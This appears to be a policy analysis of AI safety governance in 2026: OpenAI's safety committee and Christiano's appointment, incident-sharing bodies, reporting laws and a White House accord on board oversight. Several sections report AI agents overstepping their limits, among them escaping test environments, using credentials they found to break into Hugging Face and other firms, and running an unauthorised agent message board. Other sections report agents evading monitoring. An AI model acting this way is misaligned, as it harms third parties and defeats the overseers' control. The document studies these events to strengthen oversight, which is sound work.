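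In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he accepted because he believes that rapid progress poses a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

His argument starts with the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate this research within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Once AI systems can do the research, each improvement produces more and better automated researchers, which can make further improvements. This feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and limits on computing power. If so, algorithms could improve more in six months than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention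 of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The second part concerns training. Developers reward an agent for success, and it learns to get as much reward as it can. An agent trained this way might seek power, undermine human control and hide what it had done if doing so earned more reward. Christiano thinks the recent incidents show that this possibility is not just theoretical. If companies build AI far more capable than people before solving this problem, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently and thinks most people could die.

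He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. Taken literally, they imply that he expects the danger to grow, because if the first year passes safely, the risk over the following two years is about 11.5%, or roughly 6% a year. The weakest part of his argument is probably the feedback loop, since he acknowledges that the evidence for it is very uncertain. But even a much smaller chance of such an outcome would be unacceptable in any other industry, so a director can see a reason for more caution without accepting his whole argument.

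Christiano wrote that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices, and that people should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify from outside. Outsiders can still verify very little about the SSC's behaviour or results.

### How independent Christiano is

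Christiano is a non-voting observer on OpenAI's company board, as the OpenAI Foundation announced and Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. His non-voting role makes him more independent than committee members who vote on both the company's and the nonprofit's boards. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) incorrectly reported that he was joining the company's board as well as the nonprofit's.

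He easily meets most of the criteria for membership. He left OpenAI five years before his appointment, more than the three years stock-exchange rules require, and he criticised the company on the day he joined. Neither his statement nor the Foundation's announcement mentions whether he still owns OpenAI shares. A large holding would give him a financial interest in the launches he oversees.

Christiano also remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. He will recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so he will not assess OpenAI or its competitors for the government. The recusals do not settle what he should do if the committee wants to delay a model that the government wants to use. He may also know things about competitors' models that he cannot share with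 the committee. These conflicts are hypothetical so far and seem less serious than a commercial tie to OpenAI, but the Foundation should explain how he would handle them on the committee as well as in government.

The Foundation announced no fixed term for him, so he is no better protected from removal than anyone else. He could resign in protest only once, though his reputation would make that embarrassing for OpenAI.

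Christiano's observer seat gives him better access to information. Kolter can already attend the company's board meetings, so if the membership has not changed, all five committee members can now hear what the directors hear. Christiano also has the expertise to notice what is missing. For instance, a finding that Astra can control its written reasoning raises questions that a retired general or a former general counsel might not think to ask.

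His influence over a launch depends on voting rules that OpenAI has not published. If the committee decides by simple majority, halting a release takes three votes, so Kolter and Christiano, the two members with no vote on the company's board, would have to persuade one other member.

### The dismissed safety researchers

At the start of October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams.

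In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their response to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and they wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies at the time. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. The letter says he discussed this with top executives and unnamed board members, which is one of the few signs that any director was closely involved in safety work at the time.

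Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right, and OpenAI is entitled to protect its secrets. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could deprive the committee of information. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew what conduct was allowed. Those colleagues are the most likely to notice when a briefing to directors leaves something out. A confidential route to the SSC, like the one audit committees must have, would let safety staff raise concerns without going to the press or an outside organisation.

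The committee does not appear to have responded publicly to the letter. On 31 October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until there was independent oversight. OpenAI had already resumed training its most advanced models four weeks earlier.

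### Outside assessors inside the company

Korbak and his colleagues also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments cover models during training and internal use, the stage at which the Hugging Face break-in happened.

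The access is narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter a worried employee from making contact. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

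Apollo's terms give it more freedom to publish. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. The reports will assess, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information but cannot suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

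thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, though the programme could still greatly improve what the SSC knows. OpenAI could let its assessors report directly to the committee, as outside auditors do. The directors could then read the findings before anyone redacted them, and hear what employees had said even if Apollo could not publish it.

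## Attempts to build an incident-sharing body, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have built the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) that it was evaluating in September 2024. Two other efforts overtook it. In March 2025 six companies, including OpenAI, agreed to share information about frontier AI risks through an industry body, and that July the US government promised a national centre. The agreement had been in place for a year by the spring of 2026, when AI models under test began breaking into real companies' systems, but the national centre still existed only as a draft memo.

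### What six companies agreed to share

The industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, a member-funded nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. All six signed the agreement, but xAI was not a member.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) limits sharing to three categories. Members can report flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data, and threats, such as a group trying to break into a developer's systems to steal or alter a model. They can also report "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, operating autonomously or helping to make biological weapons.

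The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, all tied to safety or security. If Google DeepMind tells Anthropic about a jailbreak, Anthropic may test its own models against it, train them to resist it and watch for it in customers' requests. It may not use the report to make its products more competitive. Without such a limit, companies would be reluctant to share anything about dangerous capabilities, because a useful report may reveal how good an unreleased model is.

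Findings about capabilities probably fall outside the 2015 Act that protects companies when they share cyber threat indicators. Members therefore depend on the Forum's own legal arrangements, which it designed to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. The Forum's description mentions no penalty for a member that misuses a report or fails to report a serious problem, and the Forum would find it awkward to penalise the members that fund it.

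After the first year, the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" and said the shared information had helped it develop practical resources against misuse. It gave no examples, and outsiders cannot tell how often members use the channel. Confidentiality is a good reason not to name the company that reported a jailbreak, but the Forum could have published the number of reports or described one fixed weakness without identifying anyone.

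The Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after an event that meets set criteria. It wants companies to share near misses through voluntary channels. It argues that if the law required a report on every anomaly, the authorities might miss the serious ones, and companies might become more guarded about early warning signs. The companies that would have to file the reports fund the Forum, so it has an interest in narrow legal duties, but its argument is reasonable if the voluntary channel works.

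The Forum published this advice on 12 May 2026. By coincidence, the first entry on the unauthorised message board used by OpenAI's agents appeared the same day. A member could report such an event as a capability of concern, because it involved a model acting on its own. It is less clear whether the agreement covers a badly configured test environment, which is a weakness in the developer's or its contractor's equipment rather than the model.

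### The national centre that did not open

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. Under the plan, information would be shared "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", so warnings would go to hospitals and power companies as well as AI developers. Hospitals and power companies get no direct benefit from the Forum's agreement.

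Three months later, a private group in Florida took the same name, so a company looking for the government's AI-ISAC could easily contact the wrong organisation. *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), a press release issued the day before the launch webinar, announced a centre based at the International Association of Certified ISAOs, an organisation for information-sharing groups. It promised round-the-clock threat monitoring and called the centre a "globally trusted platform". Two of the webinar's speakers had worked for the Department of Homeland Security, but the release named no AI developer as a member and did not claim that the group was the centre in the Action Plan.

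On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" on the government's version of the centre was circulating among agencies, with several options and no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still deciding how to divide leadership between government and industry, and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had.

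Andersen's caution was partly justified, because a second channel for the same six companies would have wasted their time. But the Forum was still only exploring how to share information with governments and had no members from banking, energy or health care. Andersen also hoped that a well-designed centre would leave the industry no reason to create "a separate, parallel group" later, but part of the industry proposed one six months after he spoke.

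Meanwhile, the Department of Homeland Security replaced the protected forum for talks with industry that it had closed in March 2025. The new forum is called the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes councils for individual sectors, cross-sector problems, regions, and industries outside the traditional sectors. AI developers could plausibly form a council of the last kind.

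ANCHOR-CI is mainly an advisory body, which the department set up for an initial two years. The law it rests on lets the homeland security secretary exempt such councils from the usual open-meeting rules. Closed meetings would encourage executives to speak frankly, but would not protect them if a customer or shareholder later sued over what they had disclosed. The published description includes no liability shield, so companies would still have to rely on the 2015 Act, with its gaps and short extensions.

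In 2026, the federal scheme closest to an AI sharing centre was Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI systems discover. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it under an executive order. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and helps get patches to the organisations that need them. If a model exploits a flaw in widely used software to break out of a test environment, Gold Eagle can help fix the software, but its stated purpose does not cover the model's behaviour. Participation is voluntary, and Mondaq lists liability and confidentiality among the issues companies still need to consider.

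A new White House AI task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards under which developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also considered how to let infrastructure companies disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that public discussions of the group had left out CISA, the agency whose official had been explaining the plans for the AI-ISAC. Experts told Geller that the omission could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure companies.

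By the start of December 2026, 16 months after the Action Plan, there was no public sign that the AI-ISAC had opened, and no one had announced who could join, what members would share or who would pay. The task force's standards may still incorporate the idea.

### A hub, a fusion centre and an exchange

OpenAI returned to the subject on 29 April 2026 with *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan for using AI in cyber defence. The plan did not mention an ISAC but suggested that the government lead a "real-time coordination hub" through which AI companies, cloud providers and others could share threat information and quickly put urgent protections in place. Developers would share signs of abuse with each other through the Frontier Model Forum or a similar body.

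The hub would help against attacks that move between companies. Suppose a criminal group uses one developer's model to write malicious code, rents servers from a cloud provider, and opens accounts with a second developer when the first bans it. Each company sees only part of the operation, and the hub would let them share what they have seen within hours. OpenAI stressed in its plan that malicious users already work across several models and platforms.

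Like the 2024 proposal, the plan was about people who attack or misuse AI systems. It did not mention near misses, legal protection or what a developer should do if its own model attacks someone. It also did not explain who would pay for the hub or how it would relate to the AI-ISAC.

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, was more concerned about secrets that governments hold. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) began with a dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic considered the cause a narrow jailbreak, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman argued that both sides had to invent rules during the crisis because they lacked standard procedures and shared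 facts.

She proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body through which the government and AI companies would exchange classified information. It would give priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies can learn from each other what cyberattackers do because cyberattacks happen constantly, but biological attacks are rare, and much of the information about who is planning them is in intelligence files. A developer trying to block dangerous requests may therefore be guessing which ones matter. The government, meanwhile, cannot see what suspicious users ask the models.

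For example, an intelligence agency might know that a group is struggling with one step in making a toxin. If it told a few employees with security clearances at an AI company, they could search for users asking about that step and strengthen the model's refusals. The company could then report any suspicious pattern to the agency. Hersman argued that existing bodies lack the legal authority, secure computers and cleared staff to share information this way.

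The case for a classified channel is strong where the government has the relevant knowledge, but a safety engineer without clearance might have to build a filter without knowing why it blocks certain requests, and smaller developers might have no cleared staff for the centre to talk to. Companies would also have to trust the government that had just forced one of them to withdraw a product. Hersman acknowledged that trust was low and called for civil-liberties protections and sound governance, but a company might still worry that a candid report would lead to another withdrawal order.

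Others wanted similar coordination without necessarily creating a new agency. *After Mythos*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the federal hub for information about AI risk. The office would collect classified intelligence, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would contribute what it learned from companies and outside tests. This would be quicker to set up than a new agency, but putting an intelligence office at the centre could discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes.

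The proposal best suited to such mistakes was the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), from the Open Secure AI Alliance. The alliance formed on 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published the draft on 4 August and invited comments.

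SAFE would take confidential reports of AI security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. It would notify affected organisations, analyse the causes and look for failures that recur across its members. Reviews would cover the model, its safeguards and tools, the computers it ran on, the monitoring, the people in charge and outside suppliers. SAFE might then publish tests or detection rules that other companies could use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

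Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that reports of near misses would be the most valuable. If an agent tries to cross a boundary and fails, the public usually never hears about it, but another company's agent might succeed in the same situation. Aviation's reporting system is based on similar reasoning. Unlike NASA, SAFE has no partner regulator that can promise leniency to people who report.

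Under the draft, governance would be independent and no single vendor would control the findings. That matters because Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have much of the relevant experience, had not joined the alliance by 4 August and so had not committed to supplying reports. Microsoft and Amazon, which contributed software to the alliance and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, could connect the two groups if the Forum's restrictions allow it.

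| Design | Who runs it | What participants share | Near misses | Confidentiality | Legal protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | The Forum, for six companies | Model flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | Not a category, but the Forum favours sharing them voluntarily | Limits on how recipients use information | The Forum's own legal arrangements | Running since 2025 |
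| Federal AI-ISAC | Homeland Security, with two other government bodies | AI security threats | Not specified | Not specified | The 2015 Act, for information it covers | No launch announced |
| OpenAI's hub | The government would lead | Threat information and urgent protections | Not mentioned | Not specified | Not mentioned | Proposed April 2026 |
| Threat fusion centre | Government and AI companies | Intelligence and reports of suspicious use | Not the focus | Classified channel, cleared staff | Would need authority that existing bodies lack | Proposed July 2026 |
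| SAFE | Independent governance across the industry | AI incidents, agent misbehaviour, near misses | Included | Confidential reports | Nothing new; existing duties still apply | Draft, August 2026 |

No single design suits every kind of information, because classified intelligence about a weapons programme cannot go to an alliance with more than 120 members, while a report about a contractor's faulty test setup should reach as many developers as possible. The larger problem is that the companies in the only arrangement now operating disclose almost nothing about how they use it, and three of them were not part of the only arrangement designed around near misses.

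By the autumn, OpenAI had begun to put more emphasis on binding rules. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint it published on 21 October, cited the Hugging Face incident and other cases of misaligned behaviour as evidence that the whole industry needed stronger safety and security standards. OpenAI wanted governments to require developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also promised to apply lessons from incidents involving agents to monitoring and incident response. Its April plan had discussed hostile users at length, but OpenAI now also had to account for the behaviour of its own agents.

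### Break-ins during tests

Several developers had similar accidents within a few months in 2026, which made these incidents a natural trial for information sharing. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had attacked real targets during security tests. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet, and one attack spread to a cybersecurity company's systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dated the earliest test to April.

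Meta disclosed its case the following week. A model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked a third party's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Google also reported in 2026 that an AI system had escaped a test environment. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute said that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

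| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's faulty tests takes place |
| Late May | OpenAI staff see an agent reach the internet without permission |
| 10–12 July | OpenAI's agents find and use credentials for Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| End of July | Anthropic discloses its three cases |
| Early August | Meta discloses its case |

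The public disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came close together, but at least 13 weeks passed between Anthropic's first faulty test and its announcement. A sharing body can directly shorten only the part of such a delay that comes after the company notices the problem. Outsiders do not know when Anthropic discovered its errors, so they cannot tell how much earlier it could have warned the others.

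OpenAI could have told the other developers in early June that an agent had unexpectedly reached the internet, so that they could check their own test environments. The check is fairly simple. Engineers can try to contact an outside server from inside the test environment, look for past connections in the network records, and ask the contractor to do the same. A warning in June would have come too late for Anthropic's April test, but it could have prevented any later incidents there, or at least led Anthropic to discover them sooner. It might also have helped Meta, depending on when its model got out.

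OpenAI itself could have gained the most from companies sharing warnings. If Anthropic or Google had already reported something similar, the May sighting would have looked more like the second or third case of a known problem than an oddity. OpenAI would then have had a better reason to delay resuming its tests in July.

A warning may well not have been enough. OpenAI's repairs after the May sighting did not stop its agents, and a competitor's report that "an agent reached the internet" would not necessarily have revealed the next route. The Forum's members already had a reporting channel, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI used it to report the May sighting. Another organisation would have made little difference if nobody at OpenAI recognised the event as worth reporting.

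A better reporting form might have helped. The United crew in the 1974 near miss knew it had been in danger, but OpenAI's staff apparently did not. Employees therefore should not have to judge how serious an event is before reporting it to an AI near-miss system. They could be asked to report any unexplained outside connection, any use of credentials that the test did not provide, and any communication between agents that nobody authorised. Most reports would be trivial, but analysts who saw reports from several companies could decide which were related.

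Meta's case also suggests that an incident-sharing body should include testing companies. A security-testing firm may use much the same equipment for several developers, so one configuration error can put all of them at risk. The firm may be the first to notice the error, but its contract with one client may prevent it from telling another, and the Forum's agreement covers only the Forum's members. Developers could fix this with a simple contract clause letting testers report faults in the test environment, with details about the model removed.

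The owners of the systems that the models entered needed a warning most. In most ISACs, a member that reports an attack is its victim. Here the developer's own model was the intruder, and the victim might not have known about the break-in or might have blamed a human hacker. Prompt notice would let the victim change stolen passwords, preserve evidence and check whether the model had reached its customers. An alert sent only to other developers would protect future victims without informing the current one. SAFE's draft includes notice to the current victim.

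In another example, OpenAI was late in notifying Australia about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A centre for US developers would not have helped unless its rules also covered foreign governments. An agency that runs a portal for millions of people needs to know about an incident before other AI companies finish discussing the technical lessons.

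Developers have reasons to delay a public announcement, since an early one may contain errors, reveal an open weakness to attackers or accuse the wrong company's model. They can still tell the victim privately. According to CNA, companies often disclosed breakouts by AI agents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. A sharing body that accepted reports only from developers would have missed the cases they failed to find or preferred not to mention.

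### What the law requires companies to report

California, New York and the European Union have made some incident reporting mandatory. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it.

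| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | What other developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Whatever the office includes in its annual reports |
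| EU, AI Act and Code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | No routine warning |

If OpenAI had treated the May sighting as reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen in mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the sighting probably did not qualify. California's definition covers the theft of model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

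The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to produce it. The law is less clear about events that might precede a disaster than about disasters themselves, and lawyers could argue about whether even the Hugging Face break-in qualified. OpenAI had designed the exercise to measure hacking and had deliberately reduced the model's safeguards, but it had not asked the agents to leave the test or attack another company.

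The EU's Code is somewhat better suited to these incidents. It gives companies five days to submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model, and two days if the incident causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. The first report can give only the basic facts, and the company can complete the analysis later. This answers one of the Frontier Model Forum's objections to short deadlines, that companies may have to report before they have established the cause.

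California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. These fines are smaller than the $4 million that reporting an attack cost the company in the earlier invented example. On those numbers alone, a company would save money by staying silent even if it were certain to be caught. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, so even a 1% chance of that fine amounts to an expected loss of $6 million, more than the cost of reporting. In all three places, damage to a company's reputation, or to an executive who hid an incident, may matter more than the fine.

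None of these rules provides for a prompt warning to other developers. California may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests. This exemption protects trade secrets and makes companies more willing to give details. But if a developer reports a dangerous fault in February 2027, its competitors may not learn of it until the next annual summary, and by then it may have caused several more incidents. The summary must also leave out identifying details, which, with so few developers, could include much of what an engineer would want to know.

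One remedy would be to let the receiving agency send a short technical alert as soon as it had checked a report. The agency could use the alert to ask developers to inspect a particular kind of test environment, without naming the company or the model. An ISAC could distribute the alert and collect the replies. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange can create a legal duty to report. Lawmakers could avoid this by basing the duty only on what happened. A company would then have to report a qualifying incident whether or not it had told its competitors, and would face no extra duty for sharing a near miss.

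California's system has a useful way for members of the public to report incidents, which the industry's agreement lacks. The researchers who found breakouts before the developers disclosed them could have used it. Employees of testing companies could too, if their contracts allowed it.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposed a federal framework based on the approach that state laws already share, with a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If a single federal agency received incident reports, companies would not have to file several versions of the same report, and the agency could see patterns that separate state offices would miss. However, if Congress or the White House copied only the states' definitions, companies would still have no duty to report an event like the May sighting. To close this gap, the task force's planned standards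 would have to cover unexplained escapes that harmed nobody and require an agency to tell other developers about them within days.

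## The White House accord and the laws on oversight and audit

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord's title uses "super intelligence", the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

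Each company promised to have an independent board committee oversee the safety of its models. A year earlier, hardly any developer's published safety framework gave a board committee a clear role.

### Four layers of control

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes nearly all of the accord, which fits on one page apart from the signatures. It describes four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
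2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

An automatic kill switch failed on 20 September, and the model it was meant to stop ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Such a switch belongs to the first layer. The company's internal team should trigger it regularly to see whether it works, and an outside auditor could trigger it without warning. If the switch failed that test, the auditor would tell the committee, which could later ask for proof that the repaired switch had passed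 a new one.

The layers would be harder to run for less obvious failures. Fladgate also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had overstepped acceptable bounds. Directors cannot read that many reports, so someone has to sort them first and may miss an important one. This happened in May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet but missed the incident's significance.

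### What the accord borrows from financial audit

The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compares the scheme to independent testing in finance, manufacturing and health care, where someone outside management also judges whether a company's controls work. Financial reporting is the closest match, but the accord lacks the rules that give financial audits their force.

| The accord | Closest match in financial reporting | What the accord leaves open |
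|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Controls over payments and accounts | What counts as adequate control of a model |
| An internal team that checks them | Internal audit | Whether the team is independent of the executives whose controls it checks |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | A licensed audit firm | Who is qualified, who appoints them and what they must test |
| An independent board committee | The audit committee | What "independent" means, and what the committee can do if management refuses to fix a problem |

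Business Standard also notes that the accord sets no common testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore both keep their promise with assessments of very different quality. An assessor might help design a developer's safeguards and then judge them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai's firm sells such assessments, so she has an interest in strict qualifications, but the accord does not rule out either arrangement. In accounting, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors from designing a client's financial information systems.

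Desai also doubts that any one profession has all the necessary skills. Model testers understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while auditors know how to weigh evidence and examine a company's governance. The US accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, recently announced a service that combines an audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Frequent retesting makes sense because a year-old report may describe a model that the company no longer uses.

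Of the six conditions for independence, the accord does best on access to information. Under the accord, the teams running the controls report to the committee, whereas under OpenAI's 2024 announcement, company leadership was to brief the directors on safety evaluations. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives pressed for faster testing, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If those employees had reported to a board committee, the directors might have heard their concerns in time. The accord does not say whether executives may edit such reports or attend the meetings.

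The committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but it has no stated power to delay training or a release until they are fixed. Suppose an auditor finds, a week before a launch, that a company's monitors miss most attempts at sabotage. Management could promise to repair the monitors by the next quarter, launch on time and claim to have complied. A determined committee could reply that it cannot ensure the repair without the power to stop the launch, but it would have to win that argument inside the company.

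The accord does not address who appoints or removes the members, or whether they can hire their own experts. Its stated aim is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but it does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings or even their auditors' names. By contrast, investors in a listed company can read the auditor's opinion on its accounts.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review notes that it sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had an independent auditor could still face a claim for deception under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces much of the law on deceptive business practices, but Duball points out that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI.

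### The first deadlines

The accord contained no dates. The White House announced several after administration officials met the signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
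| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

This order reverses the one in financial reporting, where the audit committee appoints the auditor. Here, management could choose the auditor, agree the fee and limit the audit's scope a month before the committee first meets. The auditor may also start work before the company has settled the standards for measuring its controls. Companies that already have a safety committee could avoid the first problem by letting that committee appoint the auditor.

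The committee's deadline is also the least firm, because the companies will only "aim" to meet it. Directors could review compliance quickly by confirming that the company has a team, an auditor and a set of controls, without asking whether the controls work.

The dates are still useful because from February 2027 outsiders can ask each company who sits on its committee, when the committee met and who audits the company's models. A company that refuses to answer will struggle to claim that the accord has increased public confidence.

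### Six companies with different starting points

The December announcement, as CNA reported it, set dates for the whole group but did not describe each company's progress. OpenAI and Anthropic had a head start because both already had safety committees.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt releases, which is more power than the accord requires. The accord does not define "independent", so it is unclear whether committee members who also sit on the company's board qualify.

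OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors could meet part of the promise on outside evaluation. Apollo's planned reports come close to testing the monitoring, but directors would not learn from them whether the safeguards against biological weapons work.

Anthropic's safety and risk committee has only two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. A third member would help, because when two members disagree, neither can outvote the other.

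Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports are stricter than the accord's. But the reviewers mainly assess the reports and their reasoning, while the accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls work. The yearly review of Anthropic's procedures does not cover that either, so the company may need to commission another kind of test.

At Google, the committee would need to be part of the board of Alphabet, the parent company, to have authority over the executives who run Google and DeepMind.

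SpaceX represented xAI at the December meeting. A committee of SpaceX's board would have to oversee AI models at a company that also launches rockets and runs satellites. If Musk wanted to release a model and the committee did not, his control of SpaceX would matter more than the committee's workload.

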